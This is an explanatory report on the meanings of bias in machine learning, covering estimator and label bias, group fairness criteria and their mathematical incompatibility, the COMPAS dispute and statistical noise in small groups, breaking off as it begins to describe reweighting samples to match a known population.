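# Bias in machine learning: its mathematical definitions and the limits of correcting it through sampling and data adjustment

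## What does "bias" mean in statistics, in machine learning and in discrimination?

In statistics, bias is a systematic difference between a computed quantity and a reference value. Machine learning researchers use the word for several such differences, and also for the built-in assumptions that every learning method needs. In ordinary speech and in law, bias usually means prejudice or unfair treatment. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research on bias in AI, traces the word to an Old French term for a slant, such as a diagonal cut across cloth. It suggests that statisticians may have begun to treat bias as a fault with Ronald Fisher's work on estimators. Statisticians can often remove a difference that they can measure, but because the meanings share a word, people can mistake this for removing unfairness.

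### Training data, classifiers and notation

A bank that wants a program to help with loan decisions starts with records of past borrowers, called the training data. Each record contains features, such as income, credit history and property, and a label, which is the outcome the bank recorded ("repaid" or "defaulted"). A training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the features with few mistakes, and the bank then applies the rule to new applicants. A rule that sorts cases into categories, such as yes and no, is called a classifier.

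In this report, $A$ is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or nationality on which society restricts discrimination. $Y$ is the label in the records. $Y^*$ is the true outcome that the label is meant to capture, which is often unobserved. $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's prediction. The base rate of a group is the share of its members with a positive outcome.

Suppose 70 of 100 past borrowers repaid, a base rate of 70%. Comparing the classifier's predictions with the labels gives four counts, which together make up a confusion matrix:

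| | Repaid ($Y=1$) | Defaulted ($Y=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve ($\hat{Y}=1$) | 60 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Refuse ($\hat{Y}=0$) | 10 false negatives | 20 true negatives |

The true positive rate is 60 out of 70, about 86%, and the false positive rate is 10 out of 30, about 33%. "True" here only means that the prediction agrees with $Y$. We can't tell from the table whether it also agrees with $Y^*$, because the table has no column for $Y^*$.

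### The bias of an estimator

An estimator is a recipe for turning a sample into a guess about a population. Its bias is its expected value (the average over all the samples that the recipe could produce) minus the true value:

$$\text{Bias}(\hat{\theta}) = E[\hat{\theta}] - \theta$$

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a retailer whose estimated delivery times are consistently a few hours too early.

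Suppose a polling firm surveys a population made up of two groups of equal size. In the first group, 20% would answer yes to a question, and in the second, 60% would, so the true share is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%. If the firm recruits through a channel that the first group uses far more, and 80% of its respondents come from that group, the expected result is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. The bias is 28 − 40 = −12 percentage points.

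Write $s$ for the first group's share of the sample, $\pi$ for its share of the population, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two groups' rates. Then

$$\text{Bias} = (s - \pi)(p_1 - p_2) = 0.3 \times (-0.4) = -0.12$$

So two conditions have to hold together. A lopsided sample does no harm if the groups would answer alike, and a difference between the groups does no harm if the sample contains them in the right proportions. The size of the sample appears nowhere in the formula. With 1,000 respondents, chance typically moves the result by about 1.4 points. With 100,000 it moves the result by about 0.14 points, and the firm is now very sure of the wrong number. (Weights that restore the groups to their population shares would remove the bias.)

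Bias in this sense is a property of the estimation procedure, not of any single estimate. A random sample of ten people may by chance include nine from the first group, and the estimator is still unbiased. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper on the concepts behind algorithmic bias, uses "estimator bias" more loosely for the gap between one sample and its population, which can occur even in a random sample. Under the standard definition, that gap is sampling error, which averages out over repeated draws.

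A biased estimator can be better than an unbiased one, because an estimator's expected squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance. An unbiased estimator with a standard deviation of 10 points has an expected squared error of 100. An estimator that is off by 3 points on average but has a standard deviation of only 5 has an expected squared error of 9 + 25 = 34, and most people would prefer it. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) cites this trade-off as a good reason to choose a biased estimator deliberately when samples are small.

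### Sampling, labels and assumptions

A survey has sampling bias when some people are more likely than others to be included. Training data can have the same fault. Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in drivers' phones to find potholes. Barocas and colleagues note that its data reflected smartphone ownership, which was lower in poorer districts and in areas with many elderly residents.

Label bias is a systematic difference between $Y$ and $Y^*$ that depends on $A$. It can be present even when the data include everybody. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) mentions that bank clerks may be more lenient about repayment deadlines for men than for women. If, hypothetically, 10% of both men and women pay late and the clerks overlook half of the men's late payments, the records will show 5% of men and 10% of women as late payers. More records of the same kind would show the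 same two-to-one ratio. Barocas and colleagues consider errors in the definition of the label especially serious, because they are certain to carry over into the predictions, while errors in a feature may not.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. It has nothing to do with people or groups. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning is impossible without it, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short proof by counting. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner is given the correct output for $m$ of the inputs. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit this data. For any other input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions give each possible output, so the data alone favour no output over any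 other.

Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, and the learner's three observations map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 maps to 0. But the cubic $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits all three observations, and it maps 0 to 9. After these observations, a learner that started by giving every function equal weight still assigns a probability of 1/19 to each possible output for 0.

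The preference can favour some solutions without ruling out others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that a flexible model with a mild preference for simplicity does better than a rigid one, and that this explains much of how neural networks generalise. Its running example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. When the data lie on a line, the fitted curve is a line, and it bends only when a line does not fit the data.

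### Gaps between groups, and discrimination

Once a classifier is running, an auditor can compare its outputs across groups. The simplest group disparity is the difference in positive predictions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)$$

A bank that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has a disparity of 15 percentage points. Auditors can also compare error rates between groups, and which comparison to use is disputed. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, a survey of how researchers use the word "bias", Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) call such disparities "model bias" to distinguish them from their possible causes.

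A disparity computed from a finite sample is an estimate. If two groups of 20 people both have an underlying approval rate of 50%, chance alone typically produces a gap of around 16 points between them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard measures often flag small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, for differences that are essentially noise.

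Discrimination is a wrong, and the size of a disparity is not enough to establish it. Barocas and colleagues say one has to ask whether the disparity is justified and whether it is harmful. They discuss a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that in many US cities the service covered less than half as large a share of Black residents as of white ones. Amazon answered that it had chosen areas by cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor. Barocas and colleagues observe that nobody would have protested much if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit, though the gap between the two sets of customers could have been just as wide. The racial gap is different because of the history of segregation behind it.

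US discrimination law has two main doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others, without adequate justification.

*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) connects the statistical and moral meanings of bias by treating a disparity as an estimate of discrimination and asking whether that estimate is biased. In its example, employers seem to favour conservative candidates, but wealth influences both a candidate's politics and their chance of being hired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers hire 50% of rich candidates and 10% of poor ones whatever their politics, and that 70% of conservatives but only 30% of liberals are rich. Employers then hire 38% of conservatives and 22% of liberals. Politics itself has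 no effect on hiring, so on this account the 16-point disparity overstates discrimination by 16 points. This conclusion assumes that advantages from wealth don't count as discrimination. Someone who thinks that hiring by family wealth is unjust would still object to the 16-point disparity.

### Who supplies the reference value

Each of these statistical senses compares something with a standard that someone has to choose. Even in the survey, where the true rate is a fact about the world, someone has to decide which population to study. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. Its training data may have no bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but they have a lot of bias relative to driving in the United States.

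The reference for label bias is $Y^*$, which is sometimes a human invention. Barocas and colleagues point out that creditworthiness, for example, is a concept that arose from the business of lending, not a property that people simply have. The natural reference for inductive bias is a learner with no preferences, but such a learner would not be useful.

The choice of reference matters most for group disparity. The usual reference is a disparity of zero, but no dataset establishes that zero is right. Danks and London note that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the US figures they used. Both numbers are far from women's share of the population. Whether either is a moral problem depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on facts that the percentages don't contain.

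In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) describe two main ways to define a model's bias, as how far its representation of the world differs from the real world or from an ideal one. A model that predicts less schooling for people from developing countries, in line with actual statistics, is unbiased by the first definition and biased by the second. They report that machine learning research mostly uses the second, with equality between groups as the ideal.

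One study of how language models portray countries measures bias against the real world. In one test, a model votes on behalf of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, and the reference is how that country actually voted. In another, the model picks the more "uncooperative" of two countries. That question has no factual answer to look up, so the study uses a reference ranking constructed from voting records. It calls this ranking a "pseudo" unbiased status, a label that also fits many other reference values.

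### Computable and correctable

A definition of bias is computable if it can be calculated from recorded variables, so that two analysts with the same data get the same number. The bias is correctable if changing the data, the training or the outputs can bring that number to zero.

An analyst can compute the approval gap from two columns, $A$ and $\hat{Y}$. Error rates also require $Y$, and error rates measured against $Y^*$ require a record of $Y^*$, which is often impossible to obtain. The survey's bias can be computed only with outside data, such as census figures for the two groups' shares, and only if the respondents in each group are typical of it. In the hiring example, an analyst who knows each candidate's wealth can recover the effect of politics by comparing conservatives with liberals at the same level of wealth and averaging over the levels. If nobody recorded wealth, the analyst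 can't do this, and Binkytė and colleagues warn that using a stand-in such as the postcode can introduce another bias.

One property can be present without the other. A polling firm that picks respondents at random, and gets an answer from all of them, brings its sampling bias to zero without learning how large the bias would have been. Having both properties is also fairly easy, since a bank that refuses every applicant has an approval gap of exactly zero.

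### Acceptable bias and objectionable accuracy

Danks and London describe an algorithm that allocates healthcare and so shapes the future health of the population. If the present distribution of care is unjust, its developers may deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want. This introduces statistical bias in order to avoid moral bias. Hellström and colleagues find a similar trade-off in training. Requiring a classifier to have equal error rates across groups in effect limits the learner to rules that meet that requirement, which increases inductive bias in order to reduce group disparity.

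The opposite case is a classifier that uses a variable the law forbids. If the variable carries information about the outcome, the predictions may be statistically unbiased even though the system is unlawful. Dropping the variable fixes the legal problem but can make the predictions statistically biased. Danks and London conclude that in such cases no system is unbiased by every standard, and that people have to decide which standard matters more.

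In another version, from Hellström and colleagues, $Y$ records the past decisions of a bank whose officers were prejudiced. A classifier that reproduces those decisions equally well for every group satisfies the condition of equal error rates, but it is as biased as the officers were. It is a good model for forecasting what the bank will do but a bad one for deciding who should get a loan.

Stinson instead criticises the view, put forward by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2020, that machine learning systems are biased when their data are. That year, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The list of names contained no error, and the same ordering would be harmless for queues at a conference desk. In Britain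 the same year, after final exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given, relying heavily on each school's past results. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, its pupils could not receive one, however good they were.

Both cases are strong evidence that clean data are not enough. They are weaker evidence against measurement itself, because a suitable statistic would have exposed either problem. In Toronto, that statistic would have been the days of school lost by each ethnic group. The British model could closely match a school's past results and still be certain to underestimate its first A* pupil, so an audit would have had to compare grades with what individual pupils could do, as well as with their schools' past results.

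## How is unfair treatment turned into a number, and can all the numbers be equal at once?

The simplest precaution against discrimination is to withhold the protected attribute $A$ from the classifier. This often fails because other features carry the same information. Barocas and colleagues note that a model can predict gender with very high accuracy from photographs of the retina, and that it can also do so from a browsing history by combining enough websites that each correlate weakly with gender. So auditors usually compare the classifier's outputs between groups instead, which requires a record of $A$ even if the classifier never uses it.

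They also have to decide which quantity should be equal. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to three families, each a statement of statistical independence. In the table, $\perp$ means "is independent of" (knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other), and the bar means "among people with the same value of".

| Statement | What has to be equal across groups | Criterion |
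|---|---|---|
| $\hat{Y} \perp A$ | The rate of positive predictions | Demographic parity |
| $\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y$ | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | Equalized odds |
| $Y \perp A \mid \hat{Y}$ | The share of truly positive people at each prediction | Sufficiency, which includes predictive parity |

A classifier usually starts from a score $R$, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and gives a positive prediction to everyone above a cut-off. The three statements apply to scores too, with $R$ in place of $\hat{Y}$.

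Suppose a bank tests a classifier on past borrowers from two groups of 1,000, and knows which of them repaid. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, classifier approves (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Repaid, classifier refuses (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Defaulted, classifier approves (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Defaulted, classifier refuses (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
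| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate (share approved) | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of approved people who repaid | 80% | 80% |

In this example, a positive prediction favors the borrower. In criminal justice it usually means "high risk", so a false positive harms the person. Barocas and colleagues say this reversal often causes confusion.

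### Equal selection rates

Write $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the two selection rates. The gap between them, $q_1 - q_2$, is the group disparity defined earlier, also called the demographic parity difference. In the example it is 30 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is $q_2/q_1$, the lower rate divided by the higher, which is 0.4. The American four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign:

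$$\frac{q_2}{q_1} < 0.8$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, trace this formula to earlier computer scientists who argued that it matches the "80% rule" of the legal literature. (How much weight it carries in court is a separate matter.)

The difference and the ratio can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two gaps is larger. Selection rates of 4% and 2% are only 2 points apart, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 96% and 80% are 16 points apart but pass it. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the approval ratio is about 0.95, which passes the rule, but the bank refuses people in the second group twice as often.

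An auditor can compute both measures from $A$ and $\hat{Y}$ alone. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) write in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted demographic parity for this reason, since reliable records of the true outcome are often missing.

Demographic parity assumes that the groups have an equal claim to positive predictions, whatever their base rates. Hardt and colleagues object that this rules out even a perfect classifier. In the example, such a classifier would approve exactly the 500 and 200 people who repay, leaving a gap of 30 points. They also object that a bank could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and approving the same percentage of the other at random. Barocas and colleagues add that the people approved at random would then default more often, giving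 their group a bad record that seems to justify refusing its members later. This can happen without malice, because a bank with much more data on one group will probably choose better in that group.

A common variant requires equal selection rates only among people who share some characteristic $W$, such as a level of education: $\hat{Y} \perp A \mid W$. Whether a system passes then depends on the choice of $W$. An employer who wants to keep a group out could demand more education than the job needs, knowing that the group has less of it. An auditor who compares only people with equal education would not detect this.

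### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as an alternative. Their weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. The example satisfies equal opportunity because the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but it fails equalized odds because a defaulter in group 1 is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group 2.

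A perfect classifier always meets these criteria, which was a large part of their appeal. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor prediction to the decision maker. A bank with bad data on one group must still have equal error rates across groups, so it has to improve its predictions for that group or accept worse ones for everybody else. This gives it a reason to collect better data.

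The main criticism of equalising error rates is that when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalising them makes the predictions for some group worse than they need to be. Barocas and colleagues answer that an error gap still shows who is harmed by mistakes, and that the harm often falls on groups that are already disadvantaged. If nobody can find a way to close the gap, they think it is reasonable to ask whether machine learning should be used for that decision at all.

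Checking equalized odds takes more data than checking demographic parity because it requires the actual outcome $Y$ for everyone, including people the classifier would refuse. A bank doesn't normally learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it can't compute a true positive rate for all its applicants from ordinary lending records. Using the criterion also means assuming that $Y$ fairly measures what people deserve.

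### Equal meaning of a prediction

Predictive parity concerns the people whom the classifier approves. The share of them who turn out positive is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

$$\text{PPV} = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1)$$

In both groups of the example, 80% of the people approved for loans repay, so predictive parity holds. Banks can check this fairly easily, because they need repayment records only for the people who received loans. The full condition, $Y \perp A \mid \hat{Y}$, also covers refusals. The example fails it because 20% of the refused people in group 1 would have repaid, compared with 5% in group 2.

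For scores, the corresponding idea is calibration within groups. Among the people in group $a$ who receive a score of $r$, a share $r$ should have the positive outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r$$

This matters because if a score of 0.6 meant a 60% chance of repayment in one group and 40% in another, anyone using the score would have a clear incentive to treat the two groups differently (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*).

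Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Suppose everyone above the cut-off scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. A group with 100 people at 0.6 and 300 at 0.9 has a PPV of 82.5%, while a group with 300 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.9 has a PPV of 67.5%.

Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. A bank could give everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2, which would be perfectly calibrated because the group's base rate is 20%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank would then refuse everyone in the group, including the 200 people who would have repaid. Ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway if the model can infer group membership from its inputs. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data, with no fairness constraint, and found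 it close to calibrated for each sex and for the three largest racial groups. They conclude that requiring calibration would not change current practice much.

### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

In the example, predictive parity and equal opportunity both hold, but the false positive rates differ by a factor of four. No classifier could have avoided this gap while keeping the two 80% figures.

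Let $p$ be a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. True positives make up a share $p \times \text{TPR}$ of the group, and false positives a share $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$. The PPV is the true positives divided by all positive predictions, so the ratio of false to true positives is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$:

$$\frac{(1-p) \times \text{FPR}}{p \times \text{TPR}} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

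Rearranging gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

The false positive rate is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$ for group 1 and $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 5\%$ for group 2. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only $p/(1-p)$ can differ, and their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives.

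The bank can choose which measure differs between the groups. It could lower group 1's false positive rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but by the formula, group 1's true positive rate would then fall to 20%, and the classifier would approve only 100 of the 500 people who would repay. It could instead raise group 2's false positive rate to 20% and keep the true positive rate at 80%. Group 2 would then have 160 true positives and 160 false positives, so its PPV would be 50%.

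A similar calculation covers demographic parity and equalized odds. A group's selection rate is $p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates is

$$q_1 - q_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

So the gap is zero only if the base rates are equal, or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier does no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues reach this result graphically and give a hypothetical mortgage example, in which 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. One classifier that satisfies both criteria approves, in each group, 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors examine base rates before they rely on demographic parity.

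Demographic parity also conflicts with sufficiency. A group's base rate is a weighted average of the share of positives among its approved people and the share among its refused people, and the selection rate sets the weights. If two groups have the same selection rate and the same two shares, they must therefore have the same base rate. Predictive parity alone is easier to combine with demographic parity, because it applies only to approved people. Suppose the bank approves 200 people in each group, of whom 160 repay. Selection rates and PPVs are now equal, but the bank has approved 80% of the people in group 2 who would repay and only 32% of those in group 1.

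The conflict also appears in real credit data. Barocas and colleagues used 2003 Federal Reserve figures on about 174,000 Americans. After rescaling, the credit scores were roughly calibrated by race. When they set cut-offs that gave every racial group the same acceptance rate, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times that for Asian borrowers.

### The COMPAS dispute

Educational testing researchers had encountered these conflicts by 1971, when Richard Darlington showed that four criteria then in use were incompatible except in degenerate cases. Machine learning researchers rediscovered the problem in 2016, after a dispute about COMPAS, a Northpointe program that American courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

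ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters matched the scores to criminal records and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything from 5 upwards as high risk. Its counts give the following rates, where "positive" now means high risk:

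| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers found that it was well calibrated. Northpointe also objected to the choice of data, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that each analysis had used the most complete data its method allowed.

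On the main point, both sides had computed their own measure correctly. Chouldechova derived the formula above, in terms of the false negative rate, to show that one finding follows from the other. The odds $p/(1-p)$ are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Because these odds differ, COMPAS must have unequal error rates at any cut-off where its PPVs are equal. Some critics thought the reporters had set their cut-off too low, but a large imbalance remained when Chouldechova raised it to scores above 7.

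*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This mistake distorts the predictive values, which depend on the mix of reoffenders and others. It has little effect on the error rates, because an auditor computes each of them within one outcome group. Correcting the data therefore leaves the disparity that started the dispute largely unchanged.

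Chouldechova also worked out what the imbalance could mean for sentences. Suppose high-risk defendants receive a penalty $t_{\max}$ and everyone else $t_{\min}$. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by

$$(t_{\max} - t_{\min})(\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{white}})$$

If the penalties are a year apart, this comes to about two and a half months. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

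This doesn't settle who was right. Northpointe's measure matters to a judge who wants to know how much risk a score stands for, while the reporters' measure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of getting a high-risk score anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend either, and they note that the conflict arises however risk is estimated, including by a judge's intuition. The result is therefore not an argument for replacing a risk score with human judgement.

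### From pairs of criteria to whole checklists

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of the conflict that applies to scores without a cut-off. They require that scores be calibrated within each group and that people with the same outcome receive the same average score regardless of group. Both requirements can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

A short argument shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let $m_+$ be the average score of people with the positive outcome and $m_-$ that of everyone else, the same in both groups. Then $p_1 = p_1 m_+ + (1-p_1)m_-$, and likewise for $p_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

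$$p_1 - p_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(m_+ - m_-)$$

If the base rates differ, $m_+ - m_-$ must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive person must then score 1 and everyone else 0.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the argument by proving that when base rates differ, a score can satisfy at most one of the three independence statements unless it predicts perfectly or carries no information about the outcome. It also proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, even when base rates are equal.

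In this second result, a criterion is any function of people's features whose average an auditor compares between groups. For example, two groups with the same average income pass a test on that average, even if one has far more people below the poverty line. Adding a test for poverty still leaves other differences unexamined. The proof represents the whole difference between the two groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction. The groups pass a criterion when the vector is perpendicular to its direction. If they pass every criterion on the list but their data still differ, the vector is not zero, so they fail the criterion that points in the same direction as the vector.

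The mathematics is sound, but it uses "unfairness" in a broad sense. The criterion missing from the list might be income or something that nobody cares about. The theorem shows that a checklist cannot certify that two groups are statistically alike, but most people mean less than that by fair treatment. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, under standard assumptions about the data, the largest difference that could remain shrinks as the auditor adds well-chosen criteria, so a longer checklist is still worth having.

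### How close can a system come?

These theorems concern exact equality, which nobody achieves or needs in practice. A model can often satisfy several criteria approximately. Chouldechova examined which error rates would be achievable for Black defendants if their PPV could differ a little from the 59% for white defendants, and found that even a small tolerance allows a wide range of combinations.

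If Black defendants in the COMPAS data had the same true and false positive rates as white defendants, the formula would give them a PPV of about 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. An 11-point gap in predictive value would replace gaps of about 20 points in both error rates, and many people would accept that exchange. If the PPV were instead fixed at 59%, Chouldechova calculates that equal false positive rates would require a false negative rate of around 70% for Black defendants, which would make the score much less accurate.

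There is a limit to this reply. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The short argument above gives a sense of scale. Keep the scores calibrated, but let the average scores differ between groups. With group 1's base rate as the weight, the same subtraction gives

$$p_1 \Delta_+ + (1-p_1)\Delta_- = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - s)$$

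Here $\Delta_+$ is the gap between the groups' average scores among positive people, $\Delta_-$ is the same gap among negative people, and $s$ is the difference between the average scores of positive and negative people in group 2. If $s$ is 0.5 and the base rates are 50% and 20%, the weighted average of the two gaps must be 0.15, so people with the same outcome get noticeably different scores depending on their group. With the same $s$ and base rates of 22% and 20%, the weighted average is only 0.01, which few people would object to.

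Approximate fairness therefore requires little sacrifice when groups have similar base rates, but more as those rates diverge. Matsui Smola and Smola find the same pattern for features that only partly hide group membership. These features can still predict the outcome, but as the base rates diverge, a designer must give up more fairness to keep the same predictive power.

### Similar individuals and different causes

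All the criteria so far depend only on the joint distribution of $A$, $Y$ and the prediction or score. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, and prove that none of them can distinguish between certain situations that people would judge differently. For example, a gap in approvals could come from a spiteful loan officer or from a neutral rule applied to people with unequal chances in life, and the joint distribution might be the same in both cases.

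Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares individuals rather than groups. Two applicants who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances of each outcome. This requires a measure $d(x, x')$ of how different two applicants are, and their chances of approval may differ by no more than $d$. If a lender sets the distance between two applicants at 0.02, their chances may differ by at most 2 percentage points. A strict cut-off breaks this rule because it approves the applicant just above the line and refuses the one just below, so a lender would have to use some randomness near the line. Choosing $d$ is hard and involves most of the moral judgment. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a middling grade from a poor school is close to a good grade from a rich one. Hardt and colleagues say that a suitable measure can be difficult to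 find in practice, and they count not needing one as an advantage of equalized odds.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a classifier would have made the same prediction about a person if that person had belonged to another group. Testing this takes a causal model, a set of assumptions about which variables influence which others, and by how much. Suppose a woman earns 40,000, and the model contains an effect of sex on pay. The analyst uses her record to infer the things about her that don't depend on sex, changes $A$ from female to male, and recalculates everything that sex influences, which might give an income of 46,000. If the prediction changes as a result, the classifier fails the test, even if it never used sex as an input. The result depends on the causal model. An analyst who assumes that sex has no effect on pay would leave the income at 40,000 and could find the same classifier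 fair, and the data may not show which analyst is right. People also disagree about what it means to change a person's race or sex while everything else about them stays the same.

### Noise in small groups

When an auditor compares two groups' rates, $r_1$ and $r_2$, on a test set, the typical size of the chance variation in the gap is called the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1} + \frac{r_2(1-r_2)}{n_2}}$$

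For true positive rates, the sample sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ count only the people who really are positive, and there may be few of them. The bank's test set has 500 such people in one group and 200 in the other. The standard error of the gap is about 3.3 points, so the two equal rates of 80% are compatible with a true gap of 6 points in either direction. In a subgroup of 50 people with a base rate of 20%, the true positive rate would be calculated from only ten people, and that rate alone would have a standard error of nearly 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 1,000 people who repay in each group. At a base rate of 20%, that means testing 5,000 people per group.

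In the COMPAS data, the 21-point gap in false positive rates is about 13 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The 4-point gap in PPV is slightly less than twice its standard error, so the data don't clearly contradict Northpointe's claim of predictive parity.

Fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule don't account for group size. If a bank approves people in two groups of 50 with the same probability of 50%, chance alone will put the second group's approval rate below four-fifths of the first's about 13% of the time. In groups of 5,000, rates of 50% and 45% pass the rule with a ratio of 0.9, even though the gap is five times its standard error and almost certainly real. Ferrara therefore proposes a test that depends on group size. For large groups, it compares the gap with its standard error. For small ones, it uses Bayesian inference to estimate a range of plausible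 gaps. The method also gives the smallest disparity that an auditor could detect in a group of a given size. A finding of "no violation" doesn't rule out smaller disparities, because the group has too few people to reveal them.

Small groups can also be at a real disadvantage, because a model trained on few of their members may predict badly for them. A larger test set would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't reduce it. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues that such gaps are unavoidable when training data are finite, even if every label is correct and a perfect rule exists. Its formal result is weaker. In the worst case, the expected ratio of the error rate outside a group to the error rate inside it (counted as no lower than a set minimum) is at least one quarter. Equal error rates above that minimum would give a ratio of 1, which the bound allows.

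## How do sampling and data adjustment remove a measured bias?

Analysts use weighting and resampling to make a sample match a population whose composition they know from another source. They also use these methods to make the protected attribute $A$ independent of the label $Y$ in training data, whatever the population looks like. The two uses are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is nearly identical, but analysts are trying to recover a fact when they match a population and applying a norm about how outcomes should be distributed when they make $A$ and $Y$ independent.

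### Matching a known population

The polling firm in the earlier example got 28% on average instead of 40%, because 80% of its respondents came from a group that makes up half of the population. To correct this, the firm can weight each respondent by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. That gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first group and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. Among 1,000 respondents, the firm expects 160 yes answers from the first group and 120 from the second, so the weighted result is

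$$\frac{160 \times 0.625 + 120 \times 2.5}{1000} = 40\%$$

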